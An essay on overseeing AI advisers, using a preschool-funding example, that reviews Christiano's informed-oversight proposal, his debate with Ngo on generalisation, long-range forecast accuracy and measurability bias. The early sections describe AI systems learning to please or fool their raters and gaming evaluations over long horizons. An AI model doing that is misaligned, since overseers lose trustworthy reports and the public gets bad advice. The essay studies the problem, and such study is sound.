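The planner and supervisor outputs use the same data and much of the same internal machinery. If the planner proposes using a calculator, the overseer uses the supervisor's view to judge, before seeing the result, whether this is a good idea. Afterwards, both the planner and the supervisor can learn from the result. Christiano argued that the supervisor could always report what the planner implicitly believed, so training would produce a different answer only if that answer scored better.

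The weak point is that people score the answers. Suppose they wrongly expect programme B to help children at thirty, even after hearing the supervisor's best case against it. An answer that agrees with them could then score better than one that accurately reports the planner's doubts, and they won't see the outcome that would correct them for decades. Christiano told Alfour that his work focused on cases like this, where the planner implicitly understands something but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding in its answers.

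He had raised the same doubt with Dai, who guessed that the overseer was at a disadvantage because the agent kept what it had learned from all its past training, while the overseer started afresh each time. If so, giving the overseer the old training data might help. Christiano agreed that this made informed oversight look possible. But training fits a huge number of parameters to the data, and he thought it far from obvious that any explicit procedure the overseer applied to the same data would capture everything the agent had learned.

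Informed oversight requires the overseer to know the relevant facts that the agent knows, but not to understand every calculation inside the agent. This is easy with linear regression, which fits a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent to data. A person may find the line hard to calculate by hand but can still see from it how the variables are related. It is unclear whether anyone can work out what a large neural network has learned when it has picked up subtle facts about schools.

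A planner and supervisor that share a network may also share mistakes. If they do, the planner can't deliberately exploit those mistakes, but the city still gets bad advice. In Shi and colleagues' 2026 study, committees with a model's help did worse than unaided ones on the questions the model got wrong, which gives some reason to worry. Those errors could be exposed by checking a reference answer, but a twenty-five-year forecast has no reference answer when the overseer scores it.

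Alfour still worried that the planner would become part of a larger system of tools and other programs, and that neither output could represent that system's behaviour. Christiano thought this mostly moved the problem elsewhere. If the larger system was hard to align with people's wishes, he wanted to know why, and why the planner would handle the difficulty worse than people do.

### From short horizons to long ones

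The remedy assumes that what both outputs learn from quick feedback still holds for the distant future. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, debated this assumption with Christiano in a long exchange about Christiano's picture of a world run on proxies.

Ngo expected developers to train AI systems on many tasks with quick feedback and then use the systems' general reasoning on slow ones. He doubted that the systems would carry over a separate short-run goal for each task, because tasks change so much with their length. For example, increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, but over a year it might mean doing new research. He thought a general motivation to follow instructions would carry over more easily, and it has no strong bias towards measurable goals.

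Christiano regarded this as an open empirical question. A system that predicts well over one, ten and a hundred minutes may or may not predict well over a thousand. Even if it does, it may have learned to do whatever people will rate highly instead of what they intended. The two goals produce similar behaviour until the system finds a way to fool the people rating it.

Ngo replied that a system early in training is constantly given instructions but may have no concept of a reward, and is not yet good at deception. Following instructions therefore seemed to him more natural for it to learn. Christiano thought models were already responding to quirks in how people labelled their training data, and so were forming simple models of the process that evaluated them.

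They also disagreed about how much later checks would help. Ngo distinguished the easily collected feedback that developers use in training from the evidence they use to decide whether to keep a system in service, which takes more time and resources to collect. He imagined academic fields spending years studying the most powerful systems, and thought a system that had never trained against such checks would need a rather specific kind of bad motivation to pass them all. Christiano expected developers to look for training methods that produced systems that passed the checks, which would make the checks less independent. He also thought the gap in time was smaller than it looked, because going from one second to one month covers about six orders of magnitude and going from one month to two years adds only about one more.

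By that measure, the preschool adviser's twenty-five years are only about one order of magnitude longer than two years. But we can infer little from this ratio about how scarce twenty-five-year records are, or how much has changed since they began.

If forecasting skill carries over to longer horizons, the overseer should benefit along with the agent. Christiano observed that predicting the result of a slow evaluation often looks easier than producing the sophisticated behaviour being evaluated. Assistants skilled at forecasting could bring the overseer closer to the information limit, but they would not by themselves ensure that the agent had learned the intended goal.

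Neither side had an experiment that could settle the matter. Ngo became more sympathetic to Christiano's argument during the exchange but still thought it relied on an underdeveloped idea of which lessons a system would naturally carry over. Christiano often argued that people who really tried had at least a 25% or 50% chance of getting a system to generalise well, but he was equally willing to argue that the chance was at most 50% or 75%. He thought testing would be difficult because systems that had learned the wrong lesson could also look good over long horizons. For example, a preschool adviser that aimed only to please its reviewers might receive excellent reviews for years.

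## How accurately long-run outcomes have been forecast

Forecasters have occasionally given probabilities for events decades away, and a few researchers have later checked them against what happened. These checks give a rough idea of how much an overseer could foresee about children who are five today.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

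- A 90% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- A 90% forecast of an event that doesn't happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 every time. Lower scores are better, and the scoring rule encourages honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *f* has an expected score of (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *f* equals *p*.

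A good forecaster needs both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events rated at 70% come true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that will happen than to the ones that won't. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to discriminate. If it rains on 30 days in 100, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

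The average Brier score over many forecasts combines both:

average Brier score = calibration error + *b*(1 − *b*) − resolution,

where *b* is the base rate, the share of events that happened. The middle term is the variance of the outcomes, and resolution, a measure of discrimination, is the part of that variance that the forecasts capture. Resolution divided by *b*(1 − *b*) therefore gives the share of variance captured, the same quantity that the information limit caps.

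### Forecasts that came due after twenty-five years

Most old forecasts are hard to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy, examined past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Some are easy to check, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. Many others were too vague to judge, and forecasters rarely attached probabilities. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if, for example, a government agency stops collecting the relevant figures. A city that wants to score forecasts about its preschool children would have to define "doing well at thirty" now and make sure that somebody is still measuring it in 2051.

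The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided some of these problems by asking for probabilities in advance. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts he collected in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation, and thirty-four took part in 1997, including eleven such specialists.

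In each year, the forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation, and nine of that group specialised in such disputes. They spent about a minute on each country.

| Question | Years ahead | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score | Score from always giving the base rate |
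|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column is a demanding comparison because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the base rates for the next 25 years. The nuclear specialists still beat it comfortably at 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the declarations that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Specialising in border disputes didn't help. Those specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the 41% everyone else gave.

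Both groups of specialists were well calibrated, so they differed mostly in discrimination. With all three horizons combined, the scores that Tetlock and colleagues report imply that the nuclear specialists captured about 59% of the variance, compared with 30% for the other forecasters. On borders, the specialists captured about 26% and the others 30%.

These figures show that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but they probably overstate how well people would do on most questions. The researchers chose slow-changing conditions to give forecasters "a sporting chance". Only three countries in the sample declared themselves nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and some of them count twice because both groups of forecasters answered questions about them. A forecaster could also do well on many of the other countries just by noticing that Sweden and Brazil had given up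 their weapons programmes.

One possible reason for the difference between the two topics is that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than what makes borders change. Predicting how a preschool programme affects adult life seems closer to predicting border changes. If so, employing a preschool expert may add less than the city hopes.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. At that range, a simple average did slightly better than a more complicated method designed to pool different people's information. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the forecasters' long-range disagreements came largely from random error, which averaging reduces. An amplified overseer could average thousands of forecasts from AI assistants, but if the assistants are copies of one model, they may share many errors, which averaging would not reduce.

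The proliferation specialists in the 1997 group also put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Had one broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. Nobody can tell from this single outcome whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky.

Economists have had some success with statistical models over similar periods. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West tested six models on decades of annual data for ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. Some of the models were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. An earlier version of the paper, which the blogger himaginary (2026) quotes, covered 136 data series and found good calibration at up to 25 years but not at 50. Calibrated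 forecasts are useful for planning, but a model can be calibrated 25 years ahead by giving a very wide range. A city could have a well-calibrated forecast that between 50 and 80 children in 100 will do well under either programme and still not know which one to fund.

### Forecasting the effect of a choice

Tetlock's forecasters predicted what the world would look like, but the city needs to predict what difference its choice will make, which is a separate skill. The economist David Rhys Bernard calls the first kind of prediction a "state" forecast and the second an "impact" forecast, and points out that most research has covered only state forecasts.

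Bernard described a way to test impact forecasts in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal on the website Manifund. He used seven randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to receive a programme or not, so that the difference between the groups shows the programme's effect. Early results had already been published, typically from about two years after the trials began, and results from five to ten years after the start were due later. Forecasters saw the early results and predicted the later ones. A forecast of year-ten results covered about eight years, but Bernard had to wait only months to score it.

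In the study that grew out of this work, 511 people made 25,980 forecasts. Experienced forecasters and academics did better than members of the public, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Some participants, chosen at random, received advice on good forecasting, details of the programme or information about the place where it ran, but none of this detectably improved their accuracy.

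The experienced forecasters beat the academics on Bernard's preferred measure, which scores the whole range of results that a person considers likely. When he scored only their central estimates, he found no significant difference. He attributes much of the experienced forecasters' advantage to better calibration, although everyone was overconfident.

For an overseer, the failure to beat simple benchmarks is more worrying than the overconfidence. A training procedure can correct overconfidence by making every forecast more cautious, but the same adjustment can't improve the ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The extra information in this study didn't help, but it was far less than thousands of AI assistants could provide, so the result doesn't settle whether amplification would help.

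Forecasts over shorter periods look slightly better. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed forecasts of results from 100 research projects and found that the average forecast predicted the real effect quite well. But forecasters tended to expect effects that were too large, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Expertise in the relevant field didn't help. Most of these forecasts concern studies whose results come soon, so the preschool forecast would probably be harder.

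Social scientists also did poorly at forecasting social trends one year ahead. In two tournaments described by UCLA Anderson Review, they made monthly forecasts for a year and were no more accurate than members of the public or, on average, than simple methods such as using the historical average.

### AI forecasters

AI systems have become competitive with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve quickly. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasts by people and AI models on events whose outcomes are not yet known. In October 2025, the institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, were still ahead of the best model, though the gap was closing. By September 2026, an AI system had reportedly won a seasonal cup on Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting.

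Winning one forecasting competition is limited evidence of skill because a ranking can reward gambling. Suppose ten questions all depend on one election and the favourite has a 60% chance of winning. A forecaster who honestly answers 60% to each question can expect a Brier score of 0.24. One who answers 100% can expect a worse score, 0.40, but has a 60% chance of a perfect one. In a large competition, some of the gamblers will often finish above the honest forecasters. Strong results over several seasons would be stronger evidence.

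The short horizon is a bigger problem for the preschool case. A Metaculus cup lasts about four months, and its questions must resolve within that time. ForecastBench began in 2024, so even its oldest forecasts can have been tested over little more than two years. The preschool forecast covers twenty-five years, about 75 times as long as a Metaculus cup. In the invented model where each year's state has a correlation of 0.9 with the last, today's state explains about 93% of the variance four months ahead but only 0.5% twenty-five years ahead. An AI could therefore forecast very well over four months and still have almost no useful information about outcomes twenty-five years away.

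Skill at short range may still be some evidence of skill at long range. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, nuclear specialists did better than other forecasters at five years, and their accuracy held up better than that of specialists on borders, who had no early advantage, but this comparison covers only two topics. There are plenty of short-range questions to train forecasters on, so AI may improve at them faster than at questions about the distant future.

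### Testing AI on the past

To test whether an AI can forecast 25 years ahead, a developer could describe a preschool programme from 2001, ask the AI how the children would be doing at thirty, and compare its answer with today's records. Daniel Paleka and colleagues explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) why such tests on past events, called back-tests, can make a model look more skilful than it is.

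One problem is that the model's training data may already contain the answer, perhaps in a study of these same children. Even without such a study, the data covers the 2008 financial crisis, smartphones and the pandemic, none of which a forecaster in 2001 could have known about. Telling the model to ignore information about later years doesn't remove that information from the model.

Testers can avoid this by choosing events from after the model's training data ends. But in 2026, a model whose data ends in 2025 can be tested on only about a year of such events, so this method can't test 25-year forecasts. A developer could instead train a model only on text from before 2001. That model would have much less to learn from, and its performance might be a poor guide to a current model's.

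Web searches can also leak later information to the model, even when a tester restricts them to pages dated before the event. Website owners often update old pages without changing the date, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of something that happened later. If a search for an obscure 2001 preschool programme returns a long list of articles, that gives the model a clue that the programme became famous.

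The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2026 collects 100 old questions about whether particular events will happen by 2040. Ten of the events have already happened, another twenty will happen later, and seventy never will. The tester can score only the ten that have happened, since nearly all the others remain open until 2040. A model that answers "100%" to every question gets a perfect Brier score of 0 on those ten. On all 100 it would score 0.70, far worse than always answering 50%.

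People who write questions after the outcomes are known can make the same mistake less visibly, because they tend to remember surprising events and ask about those. A question about whether a particular preschool programme will close after a scandal is much more likely to come from someone who knows it did.

A model can also score well by copying people's forecasts. If it can see the current odds on a prediction market, where people bet on future events, it can match a good human forecast by repeating those odds. Many people are unlikely to bet on how one city's children will be doing at thirty, so the model would probably have no such forecast to copy.

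Bernard avoids most of these problems by using unfinished trials, because the programmes had been running for years but no forecaster could look up the later results. Researchers could give AI systems the same test, though it would cover five or ten years instead of twenty-five. That is still much longer than a seasonal forecasting cup.

### Checking a forecast before the outcome

An overseer who can't wait for the outcome can still look for signs of a bad forecast. Consistency checks test whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together. For example, the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. If an overseer gives a 70% chance that programme B will turn out better and a 40% chance that it won't, at least one of those probabilities is wrong, whatever happens to the children. Someone who bet on both outcomes at those odds, paying 70 cents and 40 cents for bets that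 each return $1 if they win, would spend $1.10 and get back exactly $1.

Another check compares forecasts over different periods. The chance that an event happens within ten years can't be lower than the chance that it happens within five. If the risk in each period is the same and independent of the others, the chance that the event happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*,

where *f* is the chance in one period. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war therefore implies a 63.4% risk over a century.

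Tetlock and colleagues used this formula to check whether their forecasters' 10-year and 25-year answers were consistent with their 5-year answers. Someone who gave 20% for 5 years should have given 36% for 10 and 67% for 25. On average, their actual answers differed from the formula by about 8 percentage points. The nuclear specialists came closest to it and were also more accurate, which suggests that consistency may be a sign of skill. But the test assumes a constant risk, so a forecaster with good reason to expect the risk to rise would fail it. A forecaster could also pass it with a wrong 5-year answer.

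Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other forecasters' answers instead of the eventual outcome. Two groups answer the same question separately, and each person earns a reward for predicting the other group's median answer. If each group believes that the other is skilled and trying to find the truth, the best way to predict the other group's answer is to work out the true one. The score is available as soon as both groups have answered, even for a question about the year 2100.

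*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert opinion on whether computers will have minds, reports how well participants predicted the answers of others in their own field and compares this with their answers to about 50 other items. Only four of the correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. People who predicted their colleagues' answers well tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds, but the survey cautions that this kind of accuracy may be weak evidence of whether a person's own views are right.

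The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war show that groups can agree closely about something nobody can yet check. The proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 29% over fifty years and 40% over a hundred, and the other forecasters gave 30% and 42%. This agreement doesn't show whether either group was right, and the hundred-year forecast period doesn't end until 2097.

An overseer could pass both kinds of check and still be badly wrong about preschools. Suppose two panels, each using copies of the same AI assistant, score recommendations for 100 cities. Both rely on old records that counted a programme as a success if test scores rose. In every city, they give programme B a 70% chance of being better and programme A a 30% chance, with no ties, so their probabilities add up. Each panel also predicts the other's answer exactly. But the records are misleading, and nobody finds out until the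 children are thirty that B was better in only 40 of the cities. The panels' average Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

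## Whether forecasting brings back the preference for measurable goals

Tax records will show what the preschool children earn at thirty, and health records will show how often they go into hospital. The city also cares whether they have close friends and find their lives worthwhile, but no office will record this. An amplified overseer can think about both kinds of outcome, as amplification is meant to allow. However, if the overseer forecasts the recorded kind much better, training may still push the adviser towards programmes that raise earnings.

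### What measurability bias is

Measurability bias is a systematic tilt of choices towards goals whose achievement is easy to measure. It pushes all cities in the same direction, whereas random error pushes some towards earnings and others towards friendship, and so largely cancels out over many cities.

The preference for measurable goals also differs from Goodhart's law, where a measure stops tracking the goal once people aim at it. Suppose a city picks a programme because it will raise earnings, and earnings do rise. The tax records are accurate and nobody has gamed them, but the city may have given up something worth more.

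People lean toward the more measurable goal even when they know just as much about the other one. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants. In one, 1,000 people chose between a cheaper hotel and a better-rated one. When the ratings appeared as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices appeared as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Chang and colleagues attribute this mainly to numbers being easier to compare, and the effect weakened when they made the numbers harder to process.

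A human overseer who reads "earnings up 4%" next to "somewhat closer friendships" could make the same mistake. Assistants might make this less likely by describing both effects in the same form. The worry about forecasting is more serious, because it applies even to an overseer who handles numbers and words equally well.

### The steps of the worry

1. Forecasters learn from, and get checked against, outcomes that somebody measures.
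2. They therefore forecast those outcomes better than others.
3. Choices follow the more confident forecasts.
4. Effort therefore drifts towards measurable goods.

The first step is hard to dispute, since nobody can score a forecast without finding out what happened.

The second is plausible but less secure, because an outcome can be easy to measure and still supply little data. Statisticians measure a country's economic output every year, but that gives a forecaster at most a few hundred figures per country. Tax offices record what thirty-year-olds earn, but few of those people attended a preschool programme that researchers studied. Accuracy also depends on the subject. Tetlock's specialists forecast nuclear declarations much better than border changes, though both are easy to observe. A direct test would compare forecasts of recorded and unrecorded outcomes, but someone would have to measure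 the unrecorded ones to score the forecasts.

Some evidence for the third step comes from charity and investment. Giving What We Can's *Do effective altruists only value short-term, measurable outcomes?* (2021) acknowledges that donors who want evidence often support work with easily measurable results, because evidence about indirect or long-term effects is hard to find. It adds that many of these donors also care about outcomes that are harder to measure. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *When What's Counted Doesn't Count* calculates that investors who accept lower returns in exchange for a social benefit will give up nearly one percentage point less a year if they doubt the benefit will appear. They are even more cautious when the benefit is intangible, such as teenagers' self-confidence.

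These donors and investors may simply dislike uncertainty. But an overseer who is indifferent to uncertainty can still favour measurable goods, as a made-up example shows.

### A hundred proposals

Suppose the city asks its adviser for more ideas and gets a hundred proposals. Fifty mainly affect earnings and health, and fifty mainly affect friendship and a sense of purpose. The overseer rates them all on one scale of value to the city. The true values of both kinds follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the best proposal of the hundred is equally likely to be either kind.

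The overseer's forecasts have a reliability of 0.8 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second, meaning they capture 80% and 10% of the variance in true value. They are also calibrated, so proposals rated 0.5 are worth 0.5 on average.

A calibrated forecaster who knows little about a proposal has to keep the estimate close to the average. The estimates therefore have a standard deviation of √0.8, or about 0.89, for the measurable kind and √0.1, or about 0.32, for the other. The highest of fifty draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.25, so the highest estimate is about 0.89 × 2.25 = 2.0 for the measurable proposals and about 0.32 × 2.25 = 0.7 for the others.

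| Proposals of each kind | Best measurable one looks worth | Best hard-to-measure one looks worth | How often a measurable one comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 86% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 96% |
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 99.98% |

When the city compares one measurable proposal with one hard-to-measure proposal, it favors neither kind, because either estimate is equally likely to be higher. The preference for measurable proposals appears when the city searches many options for the best one, because only proposals with reliable forecasts ever get outstanding estimates. With fifty of each kind, a hard-to-measure proposal ranks first in about 2 of 10,000 searches. If the city funded the ten proposals with the highest estimates, more than nine would usually be measurable, although on average only five of the ten truly best would be.

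### Whether the tilt is a fault

On these assumptions, the city should take the measurable proposal when it faces a single choice, because that proposal is worth 2.0 on average and the alternative is worth 0.7. If the city alternated between the two kinds of proposal for balance, it would get about 1.4 per choice.

Holden Karnofsky defended this sort of preference among donors in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was responding to people who ranked charities by rough estimates of the good they did per dollar. In one of his examples, someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Someone who took the guess at face value would fund the research and let the child drown. Karnofsky proposes combining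 each estimate with a prior, which is what one would expect before seeing the estimate, and giving rougher estimates less weight.

Suppose the overseer skips this adjustment for the hundred proposals and compares raw estimates, each equal to the true value plus a random error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for measurable proposals (reliability 0.8) and 3 for hard-to-measure ones (reliability 0.1). A raw estimate of 3 should therefore shrink to 2.4 for a measurable proposal and to 0.3 for a hard-to-measure one. Without shrinking, the best of the fifty measurable proposals looks worth about 2.5 and the best of the fifty hard-to-measure ones about 7.1. A hard-to-measure proposal wins almost every time, and its true value is only about 0.7 on average.

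*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) studies a similar problem in choosing between candidates. Two groups have the same range of true quality, but the decision maker doesn't know that their estimates are noisier for one group. An overseer in that position would favor whatever is hardest to check.

Taking raw estimates literally also creates bad incentives. Karnofsky pointed out that charities would gain by claiming to run the most valuable kind of programme while hiding the details of their work. A preschool adviser could likewise make grand claims about the children's sense of purpose and would have no reason to supply evidence that might lower the score.

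Shrinking the estimates is therefore sensible, but the result depends on the prior. Karnofsky's example is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score. The site gave no reason for choosing ten, and he believed that its rankings had changed dramatically when it lowered the number. A prior for friendship proposals is even harder to choose because nobody knows their average value, whereas the average beer score was known.

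In the hundred-proposal example, both kinds have the same average. If cities have neglected friendship for decades, the average friendship proposal might be worth more. An average 1.3 higher would put the best-looking proposals of the two kinds level, at 2.0 each. An overseer who left out this difference would consistently undervalue friendship proposals. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) finds the same weakness in simulations, where shrinking every estimate towards one assumed average works very well if the assumption is right but gets worse as the true effects grow larger than assumed.

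An overseer can also misjudge a programme whose short-term effects were measured accurately. In the comments under *How much do you believe your results?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author describes a study that perfectly measures an intervention's short-term effects but not its long-term ones. If the unknown effects average zero whatever the study finds, the short-term result is also the best guess of the total. But suppose programme A raises test scores by taking time from play. Its gains and its later losses then come from the same decision, so the assumption fails, and an overseer who counts the losses as zero will overrate A.

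A commenter there doubts that shrinkage matters much if a few interventions are far better than the rest. An option ten standard deviations above the average would stand out despite ordinary measurement errors. If friendship programmes differ that much, even a poor forecaster might spot the exceptional one. The hundred-proposal example assumes a bell curve, where such options hardly ever occur, so it may overstate the tilt.

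### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the best forecast can also make that forecast misleading. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate was much too high, so the top estimate is too high on average.

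If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. A chooser who picks that option therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. This disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. When they are one unit apart, it averages 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original article greatly understated the disappointment for options one unit apart, giving it as 0.22.

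Searching more options increases the overestimate. If all the options are worthless, the winner looks worth about 2.0 among thirty, 3.2 among a thousand, and 4.9 among a million. When the options do differ in value, a wider search also finds better ones, but the share of the apparent gain that is real depends on the reliability of the estimates. For every 10 points by which the winning raw estimate exceeds the average, about 8 are real if the reliability is 0.8, and only about 1 if it is 0.1.

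Overrated plans can win even when the agent can't predict the overseer's errors, because the selection can come after the scoring. The adviser could write a thousand plans in good faith, and the overseer could score them all and send the top one to the city. Training also selects for high scores, but more slowly, by making the adviser more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the overseer overrates every plan that describes its staffing confidently, the adviser will learn to write such plans.

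Running the forecasts again may not expose the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on average and changes little from one set of data to the next, yet overestimates how well its chosen policy will perform. Splitting the data and re-estimating gives the same overestimate. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) notes a related problem in randomised trials, where the usual estimate for the best-performing policy is biased and its usual margin of error is unreliable. The paper develops corrected margins.

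The standard remedy is again to shrink each estimate according to its reliability. Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser both recommended such adjustments, according to Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). In his post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and one of his own from the following year both used a version that treats all the options as members of one population.

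Judging by raw estimates favours hard-to-measure proposals that look good mainly because of large errors. Once the overseer corrects for those errors, it almost always chooses measurable proposals. Better calibration can't remove this preference, because the preference comes from how little the overseer knows about the hard-to-measure proposals.

### When pursuing a proxy does harm

A choice that is right once may do damage if a city keeps making it. This fear underlies Christiano's account of a world run on proxies, and philosophers have recently tried to say exactly when such damage occurs.

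Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). In the model, people have several aims and limited resources, and an optimiser maximises a proxy that counts only some of those aims. As the proxy approaches its maximum, every omitted aim falls to its lowest possible level, because the optimiser can raise the proxy further by taking resources from any omitted aim still above that level.

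One of Neth's examples, with happiness and beauty changed to learning and friendship, shows how pursuing a proxy can lose value. Let *x* be a city's level of learning and *y* its level of friendship, both at least zero. Their total value is *x* + *y*, and the city's resources limit it to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The highest possible total is 6.6, with about 3.3 of each. If the city maximises learning alone, it ends up with 4.25 of learning and no friendship. That is a loss if it began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain if it began with 2 of each, a total of 4, in which case pursuing the proxy was better than doing nothing.

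Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a mathematical condition, called compactness, under which maximising a proxy eventually becomes harmful. Neth thinks it is the wrong condition. Compactness guarantees harm only if the neglected aims can fall low enough, and the city that began with 2 of each meets the condition but is not harmed. The condition also excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get.

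He suggests two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in the best states people could reach, at least one neglected aim is above its lowest level. If so, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best result.
- **Actual Balance:** some neglected aim is above its lowest level today, and any reachable state where it hit that level would be worse than today. If so, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

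Actual Balance seems likely to hold for preschools. Few parents would accept a programme that left children unable to make friends, however much it improved their reading.

Neth notes that the model still applies if each aim stands for an expected value, so using forecasts doesn't by itself avoid the problem. But an amplified overseer can still take some account of friendship. Even if it can't rank fifty friendship proposals, it can foresee that abolishing play would hurt the children, and it would mark down a plan to do so. Friendship in the city should therefore stay well above its lowest level.

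Small losses are more dangerous. A city could cut children's daily playtime by ten minutes each year, each time with a forecast that the cut would have no noticeable effect. After twelve years, the children would have lost two hours a day. An overseer who scored each cut separately could approve them all, though one who considered the whole series would probably object.

Neth's results describe where optimisation ends up but not how quickly it gets there, so they don't show that any particular city is close to harm. He considers the simple precaution of stopping when things start getting worse. This requires people to notice the decline, and he warns that the effects may come late. By the time the first preschool children turn thirty, the city will have put another twenty-five years of children through the same programme.

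People have often tried a powerful new method on the wrong problem, noticed, and stopped, which is some reason to doubt the larger story. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a fast way to find the best solution to many kinds of problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he took vinegar off the list, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he gave up. But Dantzig could see that his menu was absurd before he ate anything, whereas a city won't see its mistake for decades.

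In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke found that Christiano's essay left it unclear why people couldn't change course. He suggested several reasons, including competition, lobbying by those who profit, growing dependence on the AI systems, and uncertainty about whether things are going badly. A preschool programme that raises earnings would create that kind of uncertainty, because the visible results would be good. In the comments, Rohin Shah questioned one of Clarke's examples, the use of biased algorithms in policing. He wasn't sure that people, on reflection, would prefer policing with only human bias if it meant more crime and higher costs. Clarke accepted that a measurable goal may sometimes be the better choice, but added that each such choice could entrench the algorithm and set a precedent for others.

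### Valuing what nobody records

One reply to the worry is that an overseer can value things no instrument detects. People knew friendship mattered long before anyone surveyed it. An amplified overseer could ask thousands of parents what they hope for, read what adults say about their childhoods, and value the children's enjoyment at age five for its own sake.

In the preschool case, this could help programme B a lot. The overseer might conclude that time to play is worth more than cities usually assume, and raise the starting estimate for every programme that provides it. In the hundred-proposal example, an increase of 1.3 would bring the hard-to-measure proposals level with the easy-to-measure ones. Reasoning that only makes the forecasts somewhat more reliable helps less. If reliability for the friendship proposals rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the best of them looks worth 1.2, still well below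 the 2.0 for the best easy-to-measure proposal.

The conclusion is also hard to check. *Measurability is doubly important in animal advocacy* defends charities against the charge of measurability bias. It argues that intuition and abstract reasoning predict a charity's performance very poorly, and that measurement exposes failures. An overseer who raised the starting estimate too far would favour programme B in every city, and no record of friendships would reveal the error.

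### Paying for information

The overseer could instead spend money on research where its forecasts are weak. The value of information is the expected result of choosing with the information, minus the expected result of choosing without it. This value is zero if no possible finding would change the choice.

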